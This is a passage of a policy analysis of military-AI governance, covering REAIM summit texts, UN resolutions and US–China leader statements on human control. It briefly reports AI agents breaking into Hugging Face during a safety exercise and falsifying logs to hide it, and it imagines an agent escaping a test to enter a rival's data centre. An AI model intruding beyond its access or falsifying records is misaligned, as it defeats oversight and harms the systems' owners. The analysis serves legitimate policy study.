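The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) is more specific, and both of its named limits are in paragraph 5. The signatories want to prevent states and terrorist groups from using AI to help spread weapons of mass destruction. A language model that helps someone design a pathogen would be an obvious case. Proliferation usually means the spread of weapons to new owners, so this limit probably does not apply to a nuclear power that uses AI to improve its own warheads.

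The other limit concerns nuclear decisions. The signatories call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The wording nearly repeats the clause dropped from the Political Declaration ten months earlier, but adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". If Depp is right that governments disliked the original clause because it seemed to legitimise nuclear arms, the added phrase may have helped them accept the Seoul version.

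In paragraph 4 of the Blueprint, the signatories list "high impact applications" that deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. This is more informative than the Political Declaration, which names only weapons as "high-consequence applications". The Blueprint's introduction mentions other activities that AI could transform, including intelligence, training, logistics, and command and control, but paragraph 4 leaves these out. A planner looking for a list of permitted uses might see the beginnings of one in these omitted activities.

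A planner could not rely on the list of high-impact applications to separate harmless uses from risky ones. Command and control is not on the list, so it would count as harmless, which can hardly be what anyone intended. The signatories say only that high-impact applications "could include" those listed, so others may qualify. The text also sets no stricter rule for combat decision support than for payroll.

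The Blueprint's conditions apply to all military AI. It should comply with international law, and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". Armed forces should keep "appropriate human involvement", including measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force. This last condition is the closest the Blueprint comes to a rule on autonomous weapons, but each army decides what is appropriate. The signatories address autonomous weapons specifically only by acknowledging the UN group of experts in Geneva.

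Paragraph 6 calls for strong controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, but does not identify them. American officials could cite it to support their restrictions on chip sales to China, and Chinese officials could suspect that this was its purpose. The signatories add that such controls should not undermine fair access to civilian AI, which suggests that someone raised this concern during the drafting.

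Paragraph 12 matters more for MAIM. The signatories stress that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside "research, development, experimentation and innovation" without hampering it. The fully autonomous research programme that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is a kind of AI research and development. The signatories were talking about their own efforts at regulation and made no promise to refrain from sabotage. Still, the Blueprint would give more support to a government defending such a programme than to the programme's critics.

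The Blueprint gives rivals no way to check on one another. Paragraph 10 uses "comprehensive verification" in the engineering sense, meaning that an army confirms its own system meets the specification. In paragraph 2, the signatories expect AI to improve the monitoring of arms control agreements, but they do not suggest monitoring military AI itself.

### Pathways to Action (A Coruña, February 2026)

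By the third summit, the Global Commission had delivered its report. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) has 28 paragraphs, most of them advice to defence ministries. It omits nuclear weapons, the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and the list of high-impact applications. Its signatories note the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons but add no rules of their own.

They go furthest on decision support, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The right degree of human involvement depends on factors including the software's function, the operational context, and human factors "such as training and fatigue". The reference to fatigue improves on the Political Declaration. A lawyer could now argue that an officer who reviews a hundred suggested targets and approves one a minute is too tired to exercise judgement, and that the software has in effect replaced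 it. But an army that disagreed could point to the word "appropriate" in the same paragraph, and the signatories set no minimum time for review.

Armed forces should also test each system for defined uses, conduct legal reviews and keep audit trails, much as under the Political Declaration. Pathways to Action adds a mechanism for reporting incidents, time for troops to become familiar with a system before using it in operations, and an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Several recommendations use weak verbs, saying that ministries should "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command.

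Paragraph 11 of Pathways to Action is the only place in the three texts where governments mention superintelligence, the technology that MAIM is about. The signatories anticipate that AI may advance, perhaps as far as general intelligence or even superintelligence, too fast for the "assurance methods" used to test whether a system is reliable and secure. They treat superintelligence as a testing problem and do not discuss whether a state should build it or how other states might respond.

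Paragraph 23 of Pathways to Action, on voluntary confidence-building measures, is the part useful to a deterrence regime. Governments could share information about their policies and methods of legal review, and visit one another's facilities where feasible and consistent with national security. They could also set up crisis communications to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss in advance what each would treat as an escalation, and they could use these channels to do so. Paragraph 22 adds that states should develop "shared understandings regarding AI functions or capabilities across military applications", which governments would need before they could sort uses. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed either paragraph.

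Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argue in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that the nuclear clause is missing because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This is probably true of some of them. It fits less well with Britain and France, which signed in A Coruña and had promised human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, or with the United States, which had accepted the clause in Seoul. The drafters may simply have left out whatever seemed likely to discourage states from signing, though fewer signed than in Seoul.

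### Which governments signed

| Summit | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | More than 80 | 57 on the official list | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close; 40 by late February; 45 by July | No | No |

Published counts of endorsements at The Hague differ. On the closing day, Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra claimed more than 60 (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* counted 60 and reported that about twenty other delegations did not sign. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names. For Seoul, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a total of 61 but does not name the states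 (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) gives the attendance.

China endorsed the first summit's text, in The Hague, but not the second's, in Seoul. The Government of the Netherlands lists China among the countries that endorsed the first text, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia among the signatories. Reuters reported China's position correctly in 2024, when Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* contrasted its refusal in Seoul with its earlier support. The later Reuters report from A Coruña wrongly says that China stayed out of both texts.

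The third text gained some endorsements after the summit. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Of those 45 governments, 33 are also on the Dutch list of those that signed in The Hague, and 12 are new, among them Ukraine, Kenya and nuclear-armed Pakistan. Another 24 governments on the Dutch list are missing from the Spanish one, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, the United States and China. Russia is on neither list.

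### Reasons for refusing

In A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They might all be safer if they all accepted restrictions, but each fears accepting restrictions that its adversaries ignore. Brekelmans added that it was urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use because Russia and China were moving quickly.

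The dilemma explains well why a government would not give up a weapon, but much less well why it would refuse to sign Pathways to Action, which does not require signatories to give up anything or admit inspectors. The United States had signed a text in Seoul that was stricter about nuclear decisions. Something other than fear of military disadvantage must have played a part.

Several delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and doubts about the future of the relationship, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS attributes the tension to a possible US annexation of Greenland and to older disputes over the war in Ukraine and the regulation of big technology companies. The absence of Poland and the three Baltic states would fit this account, because all four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, but they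 may have had other reasons. Reuters also reported a reason related to the text itself. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

American officials opposed a UN resolution on military AI in 2025 because, they said, it risked "the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. At the Security Council in September 2026, an American representative again rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian technology news site CNews (*Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). The United States seems to object mainly to international bodies,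 since the practices recommended in A Coruña closely resemble the ten measures it was still praising in 2025.

China's position must be inferred from its diplomats' statements elsewhere. In The Hague, China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In September 2026 China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took the opposite side from the Americans in the Security Council. China called for restrictions and close cooperation for the sake of security, and Fu said resisting this would serve "some major powers" that want to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". CNews assumes he meant the United States.

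A preference for the UN would explain why China refused to sign in Seoul and A Coruña, but not why it signed in The Hague, since none of the three summits was a UN body. The contents of the texts may explain the difference. The Call to Action from The Hague made almost no demands. The Blueprint from Seoul contained the nuclear clause, the paragraph on irresponsible actors, and an explicit acknowledgement of the American Political Declaration. But two months after Seoul, Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so he cannot have objected to that principle in its simplest form. He may have objected to the Blueprint's broader wording, which also covers the actions that inform a decision.

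Which countries lead the drafting may also matter. Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'* that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, said at Tsinghua University in Beijing that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. Zhou does not speak for the government, but officials who share his view would see little reason to sign a text drafted under Dutch, South Korean or Spanish leadership.

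### Whether REAIM needs another document

Harjani and Liu think that REAIM's three outcome documents are enough. They treat the number of endorsements as a measure of how far governments will accept limits on military AI, and that number has fallen. The A Coruña text reflects only two of the Global Commission's five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies for human responsibility. It omits the recommendations for a legally binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. No host for a fourth summit had been announced when the third closed, and RSIS recommends that any future meeting concentrate on practical ways to implement limits.

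The fall in endorsements partly reflects the state of the Western alliance, because the United States was leaving several multilateral projects at the time and some allies seem to have hesitated as a result. The recommendations missing from the 2026 text are stronger evidence. RSIS (2025) had identified three points in the Blueprint as especially important for future norms: human control over nuclear use, legal reviews and data governance. The 2026 text has a paragraph each on legal reviews and data security, but it drops the nuclear point, the only one of the three that limited a particular use.

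People who work on REAIM reply that the practical work can go on without a better text. Some of it has begun. At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators, according to UNIDIR (2026). UNIDIR also held regional consultations in 2025 and published the results, including figures on the kinds of assurance states look for when buying different AI systems. Guidelines for suppliers could influence American forces even though Washington refused to sign, because a company that sells to many armies may prefer to test its products the same way for all of them.

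There is some reason to doubt this reply. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024), South Korea's foreign minister, was already promising to turn "principles into concrete actions" as he closed the Seoul summit. Seventeen months later, the A Coruña signatories declared that it was time to take steps in that direction. Practical work also suits some purposes better than others. If Kenya and Spain learn to test targeting software properly, fewer civilians may die by mistake, which would be valuable, but it would not help China decide whether an American data centre threatens it.

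Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said in A Coruña that REAIM had reached a turning point and that future efforts needed coherence, because the UN's processes were growing. Some observers blame those processes for REAIM's loss of support. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which ran the first two summits, also sponsored the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more states.

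### The United Nations

While REAIM was losing signatures, the UN was becoming more active on military AI. The General Assembly has adopted two resolutions titled "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security", Resolution 79/239 in December 2024 and Resolution 80/58 a year later. The first led to a report by the Secretary-General in June 2025, his first on the subject. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, concludes that global efforts on AI and security grew in both breadth and depth during 2025.

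The main decision in Resolution 80/58 was to hold a three-day meeting in Geneva for states to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The resolution does not divide military AI into permitted and forbidden uses. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as the opponents. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. China neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

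The resolution won a large majority partly because its demands were modest. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a separate text that made a demand about one particular use, nuclear command, with only 118 votes in favor.

The Geneva meeting on 15–17 June 2026 was the first under UN auspices on military AI in general, and the United States did not attend, as Klare (2026) reported for the Arms Control Association. The organisers planned an informal exchange, with a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee to consider in the autumn.

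All three summits either left autonomous weapons to a separate group of experts or did not mention them. In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what should follow years of expert talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. Because the convention requires consensus, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Governments that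 look beyond the REAIM texts for an agreed limit on autonomous weapons are therefore unlikely to find one in Geneva for at least two more years.

Russia voted against the resolution on military AI but is willing to sponsor texts on non-military AI. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it, and the plenary was due to consider it in December. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations but explicitly excludes military applications, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The exclusion fits awkwardly with MAIM, which is based on the assumption that the gravest danger of an AI monopoly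 is military.

Geiss, speaking at the same Tsinghua event as Zhou, said a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He thought countries still agreed on some core principles: the law of war applies to AI weapons, humans should control the use of force, and AI should be kept entirely out of nuclear command. The last principle goes well beyond anything governments accepted in Seoul, where they asked for human involvement in nuclear decisions but did not exclude AI from nuclear command. Geiss also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. This is closer to what MAIM requires than anything in the REAIM texts, because a threshold could apply to a research programme as well as to a weapon. According to Yang, Geiss wanted the United States and China to address the moratorium between themselves, and he did not propose taking it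 to another summit.

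## What US and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 and 2026

While support for the REAIM texts shrank, the American and Chinese presidents made commitments about AI directly to each other. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed one limit, on nuclear use, and both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen two months later. According to one American official, they accepted a much wider limit in Shenzhen, covering all major military actions, but neither government has published it.

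### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House readout covers AI in one paragraph. In it, the two leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and to improve safety and international cooperation, and then "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the last sentence, on military AI in general, they stress the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

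The nuclear sentence does not mention AI. On its own, it would apply to any machine, and only its place in a paragraph on AI shows that AI prompted it. It is also narrower than the nuclear clause in the Seoul Blueprint because it covers only the decision, not the actions that inform the decision.

In the Lima readout, only Biden condemns the deployment of North Korean troops to Russia and raises concerns about Chinese cyberattacks, but all three sentences on AI have both leaders as their subject. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting includes the same point about nuclear weapons. The two presidents signed nothing, but anyone who wants to hold either country to the commitment can quote that country's own government.

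### Reaching agreement

Biden and Xi had agreed to work together on AI safety at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI, and each government co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly. The two sides bargained over the sentence on nuclear weapons for more than a year, partly because China was wary of American proposals for reducing nuclear risk. Russia opposed similar language.

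China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A Chinese official might well fear that a harmless first agreement would lead to talks about numbers. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, distinguished arms control from risk reduction when he briefed reporters in Lima (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He described arms control as a matter of how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, and risk reduction as the range of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Human control of nuclear decisions belongs to risk reduction and does not require China to give up any warheads, which may have made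 it acceptable.

One reporter asked why China had accepted in Lima what it had refused in Seoul two months earlier. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing. Asked whether China's position had moved, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today", and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps". The difference in wording partly explains China's decision. The sentence it accepted in Lima was shorter and narrower than the one in Seoul, and China had negotiated the Lima sentence itself.

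### What the statement was worth

The Lima statement was the first time the United States and China had jointly said that people should control nuclear use. Sullivan hoped it would be a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. He called the proposition straightforward and said, "You need to start somewhere." He did not predict any further steps, which would depend on China, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

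He also conceded that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. But he saw a broader long-term strategic risk because two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

This concession supports the sceptics' main argument, that the statement required neither side to give anything up. The United States had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. Chinese leaders guard their authority over the armed forces closely and would hardly have let a computer program make the country's most important decision. The promise is therefore weak evidence of how either side would behave if restraint required a real sacrifice.

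A promise that is easy to make can still be useful if the other side was unsure what the promising country would do. An American planner who thought China might automate its launch decision would have reason to prepare for a machine that could misread a radar signal and fire. A Chinese promise not to do so should make that planner somewhat less worried, though it is hard to say how much, because the promise came without any means of checking it. The statement may have done more to constrain future governments than to reassure planners. A Chinese or American leader who decided to automate nuclear use in 2035 would have to contradict a predecessor's public words, and officials who opposed the idea could quote them.

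### Washington, September 2026

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. Preparations for the AI part of the visit took place mostly in New York, where Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at the offices of JPMorgan Chase. According to the American defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks (2026), US officials there proposed a dialogue for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said that with any cross-border activity, "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

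The two governments emphasised different things afterwards. In Xinhua's report of the Washington talks, Xi said that China and the United States are both major AI powers that compete but have more to gain from cooperation. He said they should each develop their own strengths instead of putting up defences against each other, possibly a criticism of American restrictions on chip exports. He proposed that they continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. In the English version that War on the Rocks quotes, he added that "AI must be kept under human control". According to Xinhua, Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

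Xi's sentence resembles the one from Lima, but it covers all AI, civilian and military, while the Lima sentence covered one decision. Xinhua also attributes Xi's statement to him alone and presents it as something that ought to happen, so an American official could agree with it without promising anything.

The American account covers arrangements for communication. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the next day as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Both governments have therefore put the dialogue and the channel in writing, which gives them roughly the same status as the Lima statement.

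The two governments did not fully agree on what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and Mint notes that the ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. In November, Xinhua used the Chinese term for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and the term for "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

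The Trump administration's term covers all AI, not only the superintelligence that Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about, which does not exist yet. A dialogue with that name could spend years on fraud, chatbots and buggy software without addressing MAIM or what a state should do if its rival starts an intelligence recursion.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures. As War on the Rocks notes, they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Later agreements created centres for reducing nuclear risk and, in 2013, extended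 the idea to crises involving information technology. But voluntary measures are easy to drop. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a similar European arrangement.

A hotline for AI needs a definition of an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear in September what would qualify. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several experts suggest answers:

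- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a likely trigger to be an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident touched nuclear command and control, she thinks word should quickly reach both leaders.

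The trigger Triolo described had already occurred. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. As Triolo explains, a government can warn its rival of such an event only if it knows about the event itself, so both countries would need to require AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff who could understand the reports.

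A working channel could help a deterrence regime in one respect, by reducing the risk of mistaken retaliation. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and enters the network of a Chinese data centre. Chinese officials who know about MAIM could easily mistake the intrusion for a covert cyberattack, the first step in sabotage, and retaliate. A quick message from Washington explaining what happened and offering to help shut the agent down might prevent this.

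However, an American government that had attacked the data centre on purpose would also have reason to send this message and blame a runaway agent, and after Hugging Face the story would be plausible. China would want evidence, such as the agent's logs and the company's internal records, which companies and intelligence services prefer to keep secret. VOA cites Triolo's view that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

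The channel would also not cover the project that MAIM is most meant to deter, because an intelligence recursion that went as its owners planned would not be an incident under any of the definitions the experts propose. Sisson's category of accidents in AI research comes closest, but it would include a recursion only if it went wrong, and a warning might be of little use by then.

The dialogue has a broader agenda and might one day reach such projects. In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that he expected the two sides to compare methods of evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as well as ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By comparing testing methods, experts would learn something about what each country's models can do and could begin to discuss which abilities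 they find alarming. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, was less hopeful. He said that the results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe that it can catch up.

Bessent spoke in early November as if the dialogue already existed, but neither government appears to have announced a session by the end of that month. The leaders may have another chance to talk at the G20 summit, which takes place near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). In September, Xi was planning to attend.

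### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements.

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should have a part in every military decision SI takes, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said that both governments accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

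These are three different rules. If an armed drone on patrol finds and kills two soldiers without consulting anyone, it breaks the first rule, which covers any military decision, but probably not the other two, because killing two soldiers is hardly a major action. If a general orders an offensive and then lets AI choose the targets and move the units for a week, the third rule is satisfied because a human was involved in the launch, but the second may not be. Bessent was answering questions on television and probably did not intend these distinctions. But there is no official text, so a government that wanted to know what it was allowed to do would still have to choose among his sentences.

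Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting supports none of the three. Xi says that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI risks, and "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Rediff's English wording. The Chinese embassy in Washington used nearly the same words in a statement, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Xinhua also reports that Trump called for more cooperation in "agricultural products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". Its separate paragraph on what the two sides agreed contains only a plan of action for their general relationship, so on the Chinese account the leaders discussed AI but made no agreement on it.

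Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have some guardrails on super intelligence, at least minimal ones. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He told Fox News that the two countries planned to work together on reasonable rules. At the Shenzhen summit, according to VOA, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though a private understanding with Xi would not necessarily conflict with that.

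The accounts may differ for at least two reasons. The presidents may have agreed on the rule that Bessent described, and China may have preferred not to publish it, perhaps to keep its army's plans out of public discussion. Or Xi may have made his usual point about human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may have described the exchange on television as more definite than it was. Trump's admission about definitions makes the second explanation at least as likely as the first, because it is hard to agree on what AI must not do in "major military actions" without discussing what those are.

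Bessent is also an unusual person to announce a rule for armed forces, because the Treasury cannot give orders to the military. It runs the economic talks with China and evidently took on AI as part of them. The Shenzhen understanding would affect American forces only if the Pentagon issued a directive, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy permits "any lawful use" of AI. Bessent's wording is also close to "meaningful human control", the phrase the American government had dismissed a year earlier.

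The understanding also did not soften the competition between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The second remark might concern a state that follows MAIM's logic, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to limit a lead in AI.

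Xi's broader formula, that AI must always remain under human control, implies that a state should not build AI it cannot control, though neither government has drawn this conclusion. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. If Wang is right, Xi's formula would rule out such a system, and perhaps also a fully automated research programme that might produce one. That prohibition would be very close to MAIM's red line. But Xinhua does not mention any research programme, and a Chinese developer could always claim that its system was under control.

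### The declaration with Putin

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three leaders issued a joint text, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials before the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

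The declaration does not mention AI. All three governments published it, and Ozimek (2026) found in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the versions differ mainly in the order of the leaders' and countries' names. That makes it much stronger in form than anything Trump and Xi said about AI that day. Ronald Reagan used the declaration's sentence on nuclear war in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union put it in a joint statement the following year.

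The Lima sentence would have fit naturally in the fourth point, which concerned nuclear risk. The United States and China had already accepted the sentence, and the three leaders evidently did not mind repeating old language. Russia's earlier opposition to such wording may explain the omission. Nobody may have suggested it, either, since the declaration is short and its drafters seem to have avoided anything difficult. The declaration sets no date for the nuclear dialogue and does not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Putin said that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war positive but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

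The promised dialogue on nuclear risk could still address human control, and would have the advantage of including Russia. Bessent said the leaders had also held a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, according to A News. The American–Russian treaty limiting deployed strategic weapons had expired in February 2026, and the Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. If the dialogue concentrates on arsenal sizes, discussion of AI may be delayed.

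### A wider limit in a weaker form

| Meeting | Commitment | Does it limit military AI? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, for one decision | Written accounts by both governments |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | A dialogue on SI and a channel for incidents | No | White House fact sheet; Chinese Foreign Ministry statement |
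| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | SI is not autonomous for major military actions | Yes, for a large and undefined class of actions | Bessent's television interview |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (with Putin) | A nuclear war must never be fought; talks on nuclear risk | No | Joint text published by three governments |

The limit agreed in Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no American or Chinese leader has ever made against a nuclear-armed enemy. By Shenzhen, it had grown to cover every major military action, which would include invasions, blockades and large air campaigns. Armies want AI most for these operations, so a promise to keep people involved in them would restrict either government's military far more than the Lima promise, if that government kept it.

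The form of the agreement became weaker at the same time. Officials spent more than a year negotiating the Lima sentence, which is about thirteen words long, and each government then published it. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding from memory a day later, in three versions, and the Chinese report of the meeting omits it. The two changes may well be connected. A spoken understanding could be broad because nobody had to apply it, whereas the Pentagon and the Chinese army would have had to examine every word of a written limit on all major military actions, and would probably have narrowed or refused it.

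This understanding is less useful to a deterrence regime than its breadth suggests. If China let AI direct a blockade of Taiwan, an American president could complain that Xi had broken his word, but Chinese officials could reply that Xi had never given it and cite their own readout. They could hardly say this about the nuclear promise in Lima. The understanding may still have some diplomatic value, because American and Chinese officials who want a written agreement can now say that both presidents favour one. A week after the interview, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

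### "Major", "involved" and "autonomous"

Negotiators who tried to write the Shenzhen understanding down would have to define at least three of Bessent's words.

An action can be "major" because of the size of the force, the importance of the target or the consequences. If the air-defence system on an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait shot down a Chinese aircraft without asking the crew, that one missile might start a war. Consequences seem the most sensible test, but they are also the hardest for software to apply, because somebody has to judge how serious an action will be before it happens. If the software makes that judgement, it is already taking the decision that the rule reserves for people. Alternatively, each military could list major actions in advance, but the two lists would have to match for the rule to reassure anyone.

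The word "military" causes a related problem for MAIM, whose escalation starts with espionage and covert cyberattacks that intelligence services may carry out. An AI agent working for an intelligence service could wreck a rival's training run without any human involvement. This would arguably comply with Bessent's rule because the operation was not military, but few governments would accept that argument from a rival.

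"Involved" could describe a commander who orders an operation, an officer who approves each target, a supervisor who watches a screen and can intervene, or perhaps a general who reads the report the next morning. The Lima sentence requires "control", which excludes the general and possibly others. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that governments should work them out "before paying a terrible price".

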